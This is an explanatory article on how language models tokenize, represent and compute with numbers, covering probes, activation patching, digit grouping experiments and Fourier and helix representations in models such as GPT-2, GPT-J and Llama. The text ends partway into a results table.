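# How Language Models Represent Numbers, Compare Magnitudes and Calculate with Years

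## How does a language model read a number, and how can researchers look inside it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most are transformers, in which a stack of layers repeatedly adjusts one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of the input. Training consists mainly of predicting text, and developers do not build a calculator or a number line into the network. Models still often name the larger of two numbers, give a year later than a stated one, or add correctly. Mechanistic interpretability studies which computations inside the network produce this behaviour. Researchers read the vectors while the model runs, and they also change them to see how the output changes.

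Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it is small enough for researchers to examine component by component. Any two-digit ending above 32 is a sensible continuation, and the model gives most of its probability to those endings.

### From characters to tokens

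Before the network processes any text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer tends to give frequent strings a single token, so "1700" and the years of the 20th century are one token each, while the rarer "1732" is split into "17" and "32". Other models' tokenizers split numerals into single digits or groups of up to three digits, and this choice affects how well the models calculate.

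The network receives only an index for each token. It uses the index to look up the token's embedding, a row in a table, which in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers. It then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. A transformer has no equivalent of a programming language's number type, which stores 1732 as a quantity and has rules for comparing and adding. Before training, the row for "32" is no closer to the row for "31" than to the row for "war", and nothing marks 32 as the larger number.

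The model can therefore work out a number's value only from token identities and positions. The token "32" stands for thirty-two in "32 ships" and at the end of "1732", but it would stand for 3,200 in "3217" if the tokenizer split that numeral into "32" and "17". To compute 1732 as 17 × 100 + 32, the model would have to learn from text that the first token counts hundreds. It may not need the full value, though. For the war sentence, it can just compare the last two digits, because the sentence already gives the century.

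### From tokens to a prediction

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of the transformer that most later work uses. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it:

final vector = embedding + sum of all attention outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

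The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. Each layer's attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) add to the stream. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each position up to and including its own, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of the vectors at those positions. The MLP processes each position separately, passing its vector through a set of hidden units, or neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads (144 in total) and one MLP of 3,072 neurons.

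In the example, the model predicts the ending of the second year from the vector at the last token, the final "17", whose embedding contains no information about the 32. An MLP at that position processes only that position's vector, so at least one attention head must first bring information about the 32 there, directly or in stages. Hanna and colleagues found that several heads do this, and that MLPs in the last third of the network then make later years more likely.

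After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. Adding 2 to the middle logit would raise that token's probability from 12% to about 50%, while adding 2 to the lowest logit instead would raise its token's probability only from 2% to 11%. Interpretability researchers tend to measure effects in logits because components add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits also roughly add up, apart from a rescaling step before the unembedding.

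### One pass, written steps and calculators

A forward pass is a single run from tokens to logits, and it yields one new token. To produce another, the software appends the first to the input and runs the model again, and each run can use only the trained weights and the text so far, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain for non-experts in *PatchLens*.

When a model answers "75 + 16 − 48 =" directly with "43", it has to do the whole calculation in the fixed number of layers that precede the first token of the answer. If it writes "75 + 16 = 91" first, the 91 becomes part of the input and later passes can start from it, which can make a large difference. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, got at most 12% of such three-number problems right when asked for direct answers,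 although it did well on sums of two numbers. With a calculator, the model writes out an expression, ordinary software evaluates it, and the result comes back as text, so a correct sum from a chatbot with tools may involve no addition inside the network.

Most mechanistic studies examine direct answers. Researchers prefer tasks with single-token answers because they then have only one set of logits to explain. Baeumel and colleagues used numbers no larger than 520 because their models have a token for every integer up to that point. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a direct answer of 442 takes three passes, and the first must already get the hundreds digit right.

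### Lines, circles and remainders

A vector can represent a number in more than one way. The obvious way is as a position along a line, a direction in activation space along which 10 lies further out than 9, and 11 further out than 10. Another is as a position on a circle, which suits modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division is kept. For example, 14 mod 12 = 2, because 14 is one full 12 with 2 left over. Clocks work the same way, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

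To put a number n on a circle that repeats every T steps, turn it into the angle 2πn/T and record the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The interval T is the period. With T = 12, the number 2 sits at 60 degrees, the point (0.5, 0.87). The number 14 sits at 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so it shares that point. Adding a number means rotating by its angle. For example, 9 is at 270 degrees, and adding 5 rotates the point by 150 degrees to 420, the position of 14. With T = 10, the numbers 2, 32 and 1732 share one point because position on the circle depends only on the units digit. A circle alone therefore doesn't show which of two numbers is larger, while on a slightly blurred line, numbers as close as 1731 and 1732 can't be distinguished. Small networks trained only on modular addition were among the first in which researchers traced a calculation in detail, and circles also appear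 in large language models.

### Reading activations: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from activations. A linear probe for numbers multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If activations had only two entries, and "32" gave (3, 1) while "71" gave (7, 0.5), the weights 10 and 2 would recover both values, because 10 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 32 and 10 × 7 + 2 × 0.5 = 71. Researchers then test whether the same weights work for numbers that were left out of the probe's training.

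*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) traces research on this question back to 2019. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), Wallace, Wang and colleagues probed the word embeddings then in common use, including GloVe, which derives a fixed vector for each word from the words that appear near it in text. They trained each probe on a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the rest. For 0 to 999, a linear probe on GloVe vectors had a root mean squared error of about 23, compared with 275 on random vectors. The word embeddings therefore carried information about the size of numbers, though nobody had trained them to.

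The same experiments also show that a good probe score can prove little about the model. Probes trained on numbers from −500 to 500 failed on larger ones. A more flexible probe, a three-layer network, read the numbers 0 to 99 almost as accurately from a character-level network with random, untrained weights as from GloVe (errors of 2.64 and 2.23). Because the digits are in the input, a capable probe can work out the value by itself. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this among the standing worries about large probes, and Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews the method's limitations more broadly.

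Even a simple linear probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Hanna and colleagues scored GPT-2 on the war sentence by taking the probability it gives to years after the start year and subtracting the probability it gives to the other years. The score was 81.7%. When they erased from the output of the attention heads everything about the start year that a linear probe could read, the score fell only to 64.7%, so GPT-2 kept much of the behaviour without that information.

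The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's own unembedding step to an activation from an intermediate layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. Baeumel and colleagues used it on prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" in GPT-NeoX-20B. Numbers in general became more probable from about layer 9, but the correct result (here 442) typically appeared only around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction in the last layer, the 44th. For sums below 100, the correct result was the top prediction by layers 32 to 34.

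The lens only detects an answer that is already in the format of the output vocabulary, so the layer where the answer first appears may not be the layer where the model finishes the sum. A result in some other format would not show up until a late layer converted it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the logit lens unreliable on several model families. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top candidate was often the input token in more than half of the layers. Their tuned lens adds a small trained translation for each layer before the unembedding, and it tracks the final prediction much better. It still shows only what someone could extract at a layer, which may differ from what the next layer uses.

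### Changing activations: ablation and patching

Researchers can test which components a model uses by ablating them, which means removing their output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the behaviour breaks down after ablation, the component contributed to it, but its role may be as general as recognising English.

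Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is. Suppose a head adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, and a second head, normally inactive, adds 7 when the first is removed. The logit then drops by only 3, so the first head seems minor. Such backup heads exist, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, saves an activation from the first run, and inserts it at the same place in the second. For example, the clean prompt could use "1732" and the corrupted one "1701", and the researcher could measure how far the logit of "40" exceeds that of "20". The gap should be wide for 1732, where 20 would be wrong, and narrow for 1701, where both are fine. If the gap were 3.0 on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the corrupted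 prompt, and 2.5 on the corrupted prompt after patching, the patch would have restored 2.0 of the missing 2.5, or 80%.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean ones they replace are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that sufficiency and necessity are separate questions. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover it, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the output, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the mechanism.

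Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping 1732 for 1701 locates the components that handle the last two digits but misses any components that detect that a year should come next. The results also depend on the metric, since adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the metric or the corruption method can lead to different interpretations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes auditing steps that include repeating a patching result with other metrics, corruptions and prompts.

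Path patching confines a change to chosen connections, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Hanna and colleagues used path patching on MLP 8 of GPT-2 small (the ninth MLP, since numbering starts at 0). When they fed it the "01" version of the prompt but let only its direct contribution to the logits change, performance fell by 14%. When they let the change travel only through the later MLPs, performance fell by 39%. MLP 8 evidently affects the logits mostly through other components, which patching its whole output would not have shown.

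Researchers assemble a circuit by following such connections backwards from the logits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that suffices for a task. Researchers usually check it by running the circuit on the clean prompt and the rest of the model on a corrupted one, then measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Definitions often call a circuit minimal, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers rarely show this. They suggest weighing the performance a circuit recovers against its size, so that recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components counts for more than recovering 90% with 10%. The result holds only for the kind of prompt tested, so a model may or may not use the same circuit for sentences about wars and dynasties as it does to compare two prices.

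## How does the splitting of digits into tokens affect arithmetic?

GPT-2's split of "1732" into "17" and "32" comes from byte-pair encoding, the method behind most tokenizers. This algorithm starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Because it treats digits like letters, the resulting number tokens are irregular. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) mapped the three-digit strings in GPT-3's vocabulary and found that they include nearly all the multiples of 10 but otherwise follow no clear pattern. The tokenizer therefore splits four-digit numbers in different places, so the second token may begin at the hundreds digit in one number and at the tens digit in another.

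### Which models use which tokens

Developers have mostly replaced these irregular splits with one of two schemes. Single-digit tokenisation gives each digit its own token. Multi-digit tokenisation has a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and the tokeniser cuts longer numerals into groups of three, normally starting from the left. By May 2024, the main open models already used one of these two schemes, according to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024).

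| Scheme | "1732" becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular byte-pair merges | 17, 32 (in GPT-2) | OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, GPT-J, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 |
| Single digits | 1, 7, 3, 2 | Google's PaLM and Gemma 1 to 3, Meta's Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen up to Qwen3, DeepSeek-V2, Microsoft's Phi-3 |
| Groups of up to three | 173, 2 | OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4 |

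Most of the entries for open models come from *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), which lists the largest integer with its own token in each public vocabulary. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) covers Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025. Neither list includes open models from 2026. Qwen 2.5 and the later Gemma 3 use single-digit tokens, so the claim in *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) that all the latest models used three-digit tokens was too strong.

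Less information is available about closed models. Singh and Strouse found irregular number tokens in Claude 2.1 in 2023. Hugging Face's study *From Digits to Decisions* mentions a rumour that Claude groups digits from the right.

Llama, DeepSeek and Phi moved from single-digit tokens to groups of three digits. A nine-digit number then takes three tokens instead of nine, so the same number of training tokens covers more numerical text, and the model needs fewer forward passes to write a number. Singh and Strouse suspect that OpenAI chose groups for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this reason.

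### Grouping from the left and from the right

Grouping has a cost when place values don't line up. Take 4321 + 5679 = 10000. Cut into threes from the left, it reads

432|1 + 567|9 = 100|00

Here 432 and 567 count tens, while 100 counts hundreds. To get the first answer token, the model has to add 432 and 567 to get 999 tens, add the carry from 1 + 9 to reach 1,000 tens, and then convert this to 100 hundreds, with the leftover zero going into the next token. Cut from the right, the same sum reads

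4|321 + 5|679 = 10|000

Grouping digits from the right gives 4|321 + 5|679 = 10|000. Here 321 + 679 gives 000 and a carry, and 4 + 5 plus the carry gives 10. As in column addition, each answer token depends only on the two tokens above it and any carry. Grouping from the left also lines up the tokens if both addends and the sum have the same length, as in 432|1 + 123|4 = 555|5.

Singh and Strouse tested the effect on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so they used commas to force grouping from the right. The tokenizer has no token that mixes digits and commas, so it must split "8,302,080" at the commas. Each addend had seven to nine digits, and eight worked examples preceded each problem. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6% of 90 problems without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

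Commas seem to help because they group digits from the right. Their familiarity from training text probably matters little, since spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hashes in the same places worked about as well. Separators also add tokens, which give the model extra passes in which to calculate. But when Singh and Strouse tried separators that kept the left grouping, or extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, accuracy stayed below that of right grouping.

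A larger set of 1,300 problems showed where left grouping fails. If the answer was as long as one of the addends, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right. If it was longer than both, as in 4321 + 5679, accuracy fell to 8.25%. One such problem is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, which left grouping turns into

830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36

In almost all its wrong answers to such problems, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In this example, it would write 118 and then get the 3 wrong. The wrong digit was off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but otherwise looked random. The number of carries made no clear difference. Singh and Strouse take the consistent position of the error as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure rather than loosely matching problems to similar ones from training. They couldn't trace that procedure because they had no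 access to the model's weights.

With right grouping, GPT-3.5 made only 25 errors in the 1,300 problems. In 24 of them, it was off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. The accuracy gap between the two groupings shrank in GPT-4's June 2023 version and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. All these models are from 2023, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how well current models add.

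### Regrouping digits in a trained model

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the worked examples repeated each problem with commas before answering it, the model did nearly as well as on problems that had commas from the start. Examples that only put commas in the answer helped less, so the model apparently needs the problem itself in the better grouping.

With an open model, researchers can supply the tokens directly, without separators. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer splits 8492079913 into 849|207|991|3, and the researchers supplied 8|492|079|913 instead. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% without retraining, even though the tokenizer never splits a plain number this way.

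Hugging Face ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found a smaller gain. Average accuracy on addition rose from 0.699 to 0.791, and the other operations didn't change significantly. For sums that need an extra token, the benefit of right grouping depended on the length of the numbers. Left grouping was slightly better for lengths divisible by three, while right grouping was better at the next two lengths, with a larger lead at the second. This may partly explain why Zheng and colleagues, who tested ten-digit numbers, found a larger gain than Hugging Face's average over all lengths, since ten is one more than a multiple of three.

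This flexibility has limits. Zheng and colleagues found it in models that had undergone instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Base models, which had only learned to continue text, produced garbled words when given input as single characters. Larger changes to the number tokens also reduced performance. When Hugging Face gave Llama 3 single digits, accuracy dropped for numbers longer than a few digits, and when Yang and colleagues changed the tokenizer while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, performance fell substantially. Right grouping probably works because it only rearranges three-digit tokens that the model already handles.

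### Training the same model with different tokens

Comparing finished models can't settle which scheme is best, because the models also differ in data, size and training. Singh and Strouse said the ideal experiment would be to train one architecture on one dataset with several tokenizers, but considered it too expensive for academics. Hugging Face ran this experiment on a modest scale, with models of about 1.45 billion parameters trained on about 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code.

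The model with single-digit tokens and the one that grouped digits in threes from the right scored about the same on one- and two-digit arithmetic. On three-digit problems, the model with single-digit tokens got 26% right, compared with 11% for right grouping, 7% for left grouping and 6% for GPT-2's irregular tokens. On five-digit problems, the scores were 14%, 5%, 3% and 2%, in the same order. The differences were smaller on word problems.

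Differences in depth complicate the comparison. A larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, so Hugging Face gave models with larger vocabularies fewer layers to keep the total size constant. The three-digit models were therefore shallower. But depth can't explain why the irregular tokens came last, because GPT-2's vocabulary is the smallest of those tested.

Yang and colleagues compared one-, two- and three-digit tokens that always lined up by place value, so misalignment could not affect the results. They trained each model from scratch on a single task with numbers of up to eight digits. Single-digit tokens still gave the best results on integer addition, decimal addition and integer multiplication, and by a large margin on numbers longer than those in training. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, longer tokens partly closed the gap but never clearly outperformed single digits.

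Longer tokens have a disadvantage besides misalignment. Yang and colleagues point out that each extra digit multiplies the number of possible tokens by ten, and that, unlike words, these tokens occur with fairly even frequency. Predicting a number token also usually requires a calculation, and a model with three-digit tokens has to work out all three digits at once.

In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) looks for a way to judge a tokenizer before training a model on it. In her pretraining experiments, which varied only the tokenizer, measures of digit handling correlated with accuracy on tasks. However, one of her measures, which compares token boundaries with those of groups of three digits from the right, doesn't match the training results above. It is an F1 score, which penalises both missing and extra boundaries. For 1732, the split 1|732 scores 1 and 173|2 scores 0, but 1|7|3|2 scores only 0.5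 because two of its three boundaries are extra. The measure would therefore rank single digits below right-grouped threes, although single digits did better in both sets of experiments.

### Input tokens and output tokens

Training a model with a different tokenizer changes both how it reads a problem and how it writes the answer. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the effect on writing the answer is more important and that researchers have overlooked it. To answer 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one forward pass, while a model with single-digit tokens has three passes, one for each digit.

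A random guess at a three-digit number is equally likely to be right whether the number is one token (one chance in 1,000) or three (one in ten for each digit), but the feedback in training differs. With one token, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct number. It is the same whether the rest goes to 579 or to 132, so it doesn't show which digit was wrong. With three tokens, each digit has its own loss.

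To separate the effects of input and output tokens, Baeumel and colleagues trained four kinds of small transformer on three-digit addition, covering every combination of digit or whole-number tokens in the input and output. All had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and the loss covered only the answer. They trained each kind ten times, from different random starting points, at each of 18 training settings. They also reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. With the units first, a model can write each digit without working out later ones.

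These are the average accuracies on 500 unseen problems for the five best saved versions of each kind:

| | Writes digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the output format and hardly at all on the input format. They base this mainly on the training curves, which are similar for models with the same output format. The accuracies in the table support the conclusion less clearly. Writing digits instead of whole numbers adds 13.3 percentage points for models that read whole numbers, and reading digits adds 13.6 for models that write whole numbers. Input and output format matter about equally in these comparisons, and only the models that use whole numbers for both do badly. The table reports the best versions from runs with various settings, so it shows what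 accuracy each kind of model can reach but not how reliably it reaches it.

The probes give stronger support. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to read the digits of the answer from the residual stream at the equals sign, before the model wrote anything. In models that write one digit at a time, the probes could read only the units digit, which these models write first. In the final layer, their accuracy on the other two digits was between 10% and 18%, compared with 10% for guessing. In models that write the whole number at once, information about all three digits was available by the last layer. The pattern was the same for both input formats. Their explanation, which they call the minimal computation hypothesis, is that training pushes a model to work out what the next token requires but puts no direct pressure on it to work out more.

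However, predicting the next token can require working out more than one digit. In normal order, a model that adds 347 + 261 = 608 has to account for the carry from the tens before it can write the 6. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order, later digits became easier to decode, as they had expected. Probe accuracy on the second digit rose from 11% to 29% in models that read and write numbers digit by digit, and from 12% to 69% in models that read numbers whole but write them digit by digit. Output tokens alone don't explain why the input format made such a difference here.

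The experiment also can't show whether digit outputs help because the model gets separate feedback on each digit or because writing three tokens gives it three passes in which to calculate. No one has repeated the experiment on a large commercial model, since these use the same tokenizer for input and output. Zheng and colleagues nearly doubled Llama's accuracy by changing only the tokens of the problem, so the grouping of the input clearly matters in that model. This doesn't contradict the results on small models, because Baeumel and colleagues padded every number to three digits. Their groups therefore always lined up, and they tested the size of the tokens, not the direction of grouping.

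Comparisons between models need more care if output tokens change the task. Of 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, Baeumel and colleagues found 11 that mentioned how the tested models tokenise numbers. Another 83 compared single-digit with multi-digit models without mentioning the difference. When Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 score differently on a set of sums, part of the gap may come from Llama having to produce three digits at a time. Baeumel and colleagues claim only that readers can't tell whether this changes the conclusions of any particular paper.

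How digits are split can also affect the features that researchers find inside models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that small models trained on six-digit addition learned periodic number features with three-digit tokens but not with six-digit ones. The way dates such as 2024-03-15 are split may matter too. Not every weakness depends on the tokens, though. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a problem with carries that appeared under every tokenization scheme it tested.

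### Encoding the value directly

*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still calls number tokenisation a persistent bottleneck. One response, Number Token Loss, keeps the tokens but changes the loss by adding a term based on numerical distance, so that 579 counts as a better guess for 578 than 132 does. Other researchers give the model the value of a number as part of its input.

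xVal, which Golkar and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses one token for all numbers and multiplies its learned vector by the value. Apart from rescaling, the vector for 32 is 32 times as long as the vector for 1. According to *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026), this works well for values that lie between those seen in training, but it loses the exact digits. The vectors for 1731 and 1732 differ in length by less than 0.1%, which is a problem if the answer has to be exact. Singh and Strouse add that the method suits purely numerical outputs and not numbers mixed with text.

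Fourier number embeddings preserve a number's digits by placing the number on several circles, with periods such as 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The number 1732 sits at 72 degrees on the first circle (2 tenths of a turn), about 115 on the second (32 hundredths), about 264 on the third and about 62 on the fourth. The first circle gives the units digit, and each further circle adds the next digit. Designers have to fix the range and precision in advance by choosing the periods, and the model needs an extra output step to turn positions on the circles back into digits.

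*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) introduces BitTokens, which also use one token per number. They encode the value as the bits of the floating-point format in which computers store numbers. In one comparison with single-digit tokens, BitTokens raised a score based on relative error (higher is better) from 0.797 to 0.985 for multiplication and from 0.550 to 0.983 for division. They left the score for addition at 0.965 but lowered the score for calculating a mean from 0.779 to 0.381.

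Dutulescu and colleagues keep the ordinary digits and put an extra token in front of each number. A small network computes this token's vector from the number's digits, sign and length. When the model generates a number, it has no digits to compute the vector from yet, so it predicts the vector from its activations and then writes the digits. The model has to be trained on its own predictions, which takes a second forward pass and doubles the computation needed for training.

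The method modestly raised the share of exactly correct answers, from 68.7% to 72.4%, in GPT-2-sized models trained from scratch on arithmetic and related number tasks. On multiplication, the share rose from 24.5% to 36.7%. An older method, which has the model write the number of digits before the number itself, reached 54.5% on multiplication but did worse overall. Dutulescu and colleagues describe their experiments as a prototype and haven't tested the method on a large pretrained model.

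No deployed language model is publicly known to use any of these value encodings, and the open models in the table above all use ordinary number tokens. Adding a new encoding to an already trained model may also be difficult, since Llama-3.1-8B performed badly when Yang and colleagues changed its tokenizer during fine-tuning.

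## In what form are numbers stored inside the model?

Fourier number embeddings are designed to put numbers on circles. Many ordinary language models develop something similar in training, although it isn't built into them. The vectors for their number tokens contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Since 2024, researchers have worked out much of how these patterns encode a value and partly explained where they come from.

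### The number 47 on four circles

When two directions in activation space together hold a number's position on a circle, researchers call the pair a Fourier feature. The number 47 has these angles on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, once full turns are dropped:

| Period | Turns (47 ÷ T) | Angle | What the angle gives | Gap between neighbouring points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.5 | 180° | 47 is odd | 180° |
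| 5 | 9.4 | 144° | remainder 2 after division by 5 | 72° |
| 10 | 4.7 | 252° | units digit 7 | 36° |
| 100 | 0.47 | 169.2° | position between 0 and 99 | 3.6° |

The gaps between neighboring points matter because activations are noisy. Suppose the number is 47 and a later layer can read each angle only to within 15 degrees. The circle with period 100 then narrows the number to between 43 and 51. The circle with period 10 still gives the last digit as 7, which leaves only 47. In principle, periods 2 and 5 add nothing to period 10, because together they determine the same last digit. For example, an odd number with remainder 2 after division by 5 must end in 7. But the points on these two circles are further apart, so noise is less likely to cause a misreading.

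The same waves can give the correct answer the highest logit. Suppose there are four waves of height 1, one for each period, that all peak at 47, and each number's score is the sum of the waves at that number. Then 47 scores 4, while 46 and 48 score only about 1.1. But 37 and 57 score about 3.8, because only the wave with the longest period has a different value there than at 47. A model that worked this way would be off by ten more often than by one.

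### Periodic patterns in pretrained models

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a token for every integer up to 520. They treated each entry of the embedding vector as a curve over n, from 0 to 520. A Fourier transform splits a curve into waves of different periods and measures the strength of each. Among the waves with short periods, those with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 were especially strong. A wave with period 2.5 completes two turns every five numbers, so its value at n also depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 5. The embeddings of other pretrained models had similar peaks in strength.

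To test whether GPT-2-XL needs these waves, the researchers fine-tuned it on addition, where it reached 99.7% accuracy, and then filtered waves out of the outputs of all its layers. Accuracy fell to 27.1% without the waves with periods of about ten or less, and to 5.9% without the longer ones. The errors are consistent with long waves carrying a number's rough value and short waves carrying its units digit. When the researchers removed long waves from the MLPs alone, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the units digit right. When they removed short waves from the attention layers alone, it missed by less than 6.

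Two larger open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, had the same spikes in their intermediate logits without any fine-tuning. With four worked examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's errors were also multiples of 10, but this is only weak evidence about what happens inside those closed models, since any method that gets individual digits wrong could produce the same errors.

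Pretraining seems to contribute the number embeddings. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the sums from random weights, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, developed no spikes and was often off by one. GPT-2 small, trained the same way, reached 54%. When they gave GPT-2 small pretrained number embeddings, froze those embeddings and started all other weights at random, it reached 100% in each of five runs. Pretrained embeddings contain much besides periodic waves, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the waves caused the improvement.

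### One circle per digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the errors Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. Levy and Geva argued that the model would mostly miss by small amounts if it stored each number as an approximate value, so they suspected that it stores each digit separately.

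They used a separate probe for each digit, which outputs a point on a circle. For 47, the units probe should output the point for 7, at 252 degrees, and the tens probe the point for 4, at 144 degrees. They trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, accuracy was 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in other bases mostly stayed below 20%, and base 5 did best among them. A single circle for all 2,000 numbers gave the right value less than 1% of the time, as expected with neighbouring points only 0.18 degrees apart.

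Mistral's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so its digit circles could simply reflect the input. Llama's circles are harder to explain this way, because its tokenizer treats 347 as one token whose index doesn't indicate the digits. The circles also seem to represent the number itself, not just its written digits. Without further training, the probes recovered up to 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" when Llama was given them as words.

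The researchers then changed the digits inside Llama. On a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they reversed the activation along the two directions of the tens probe. This moves the point half a turn, or five digits on, so the 7 becomes a 2 and the model should answer 325. Llama gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the units and hundreds. About half of the answers came close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar edit along a straight line gave the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

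These directions clearly influence the answer, but the intervention succeeded only 10 to 15% of the time. Levy and Geva also had to multiply the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which Llama still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may also hold the number in a second form, or that some information had already moved elsewhere before layer 3, where they intervened.

### Circles around a line

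A model could store numbers along a plain number line as well as in waves and digit circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of both waves and a line in GPT-J. They ran the model on the integers from 0 to 360 and found that its representations after the first layer had strong repeating components with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the numbers 0 to 99, position along the first of these directions rose almost in a straight line with the number.

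A point that moves around a circle while it advances along a line traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed a generalised version with one line and four circles:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the model's activation for the number a, and B(a) is a list of nine values. For 47, the list is about [47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98, 0.19]. The third value, the sine for period 2, is zero for every whole number, so the formula effectively has eight components. The matrix C, which the researchers found by linear regression, is the same for every number. In GPT-J, it turns the nine values into a vector of 4,096 entries.

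A good fit could still miss what the model relies on, so they tested it with activation patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the helix's version of the right one, and measured how far the logit of the right answer rose. For comparison, they patched in the actual activation, a fit with the circles but no line, and a reconstruction from the first nine PCA directions. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer:

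| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine PCA directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
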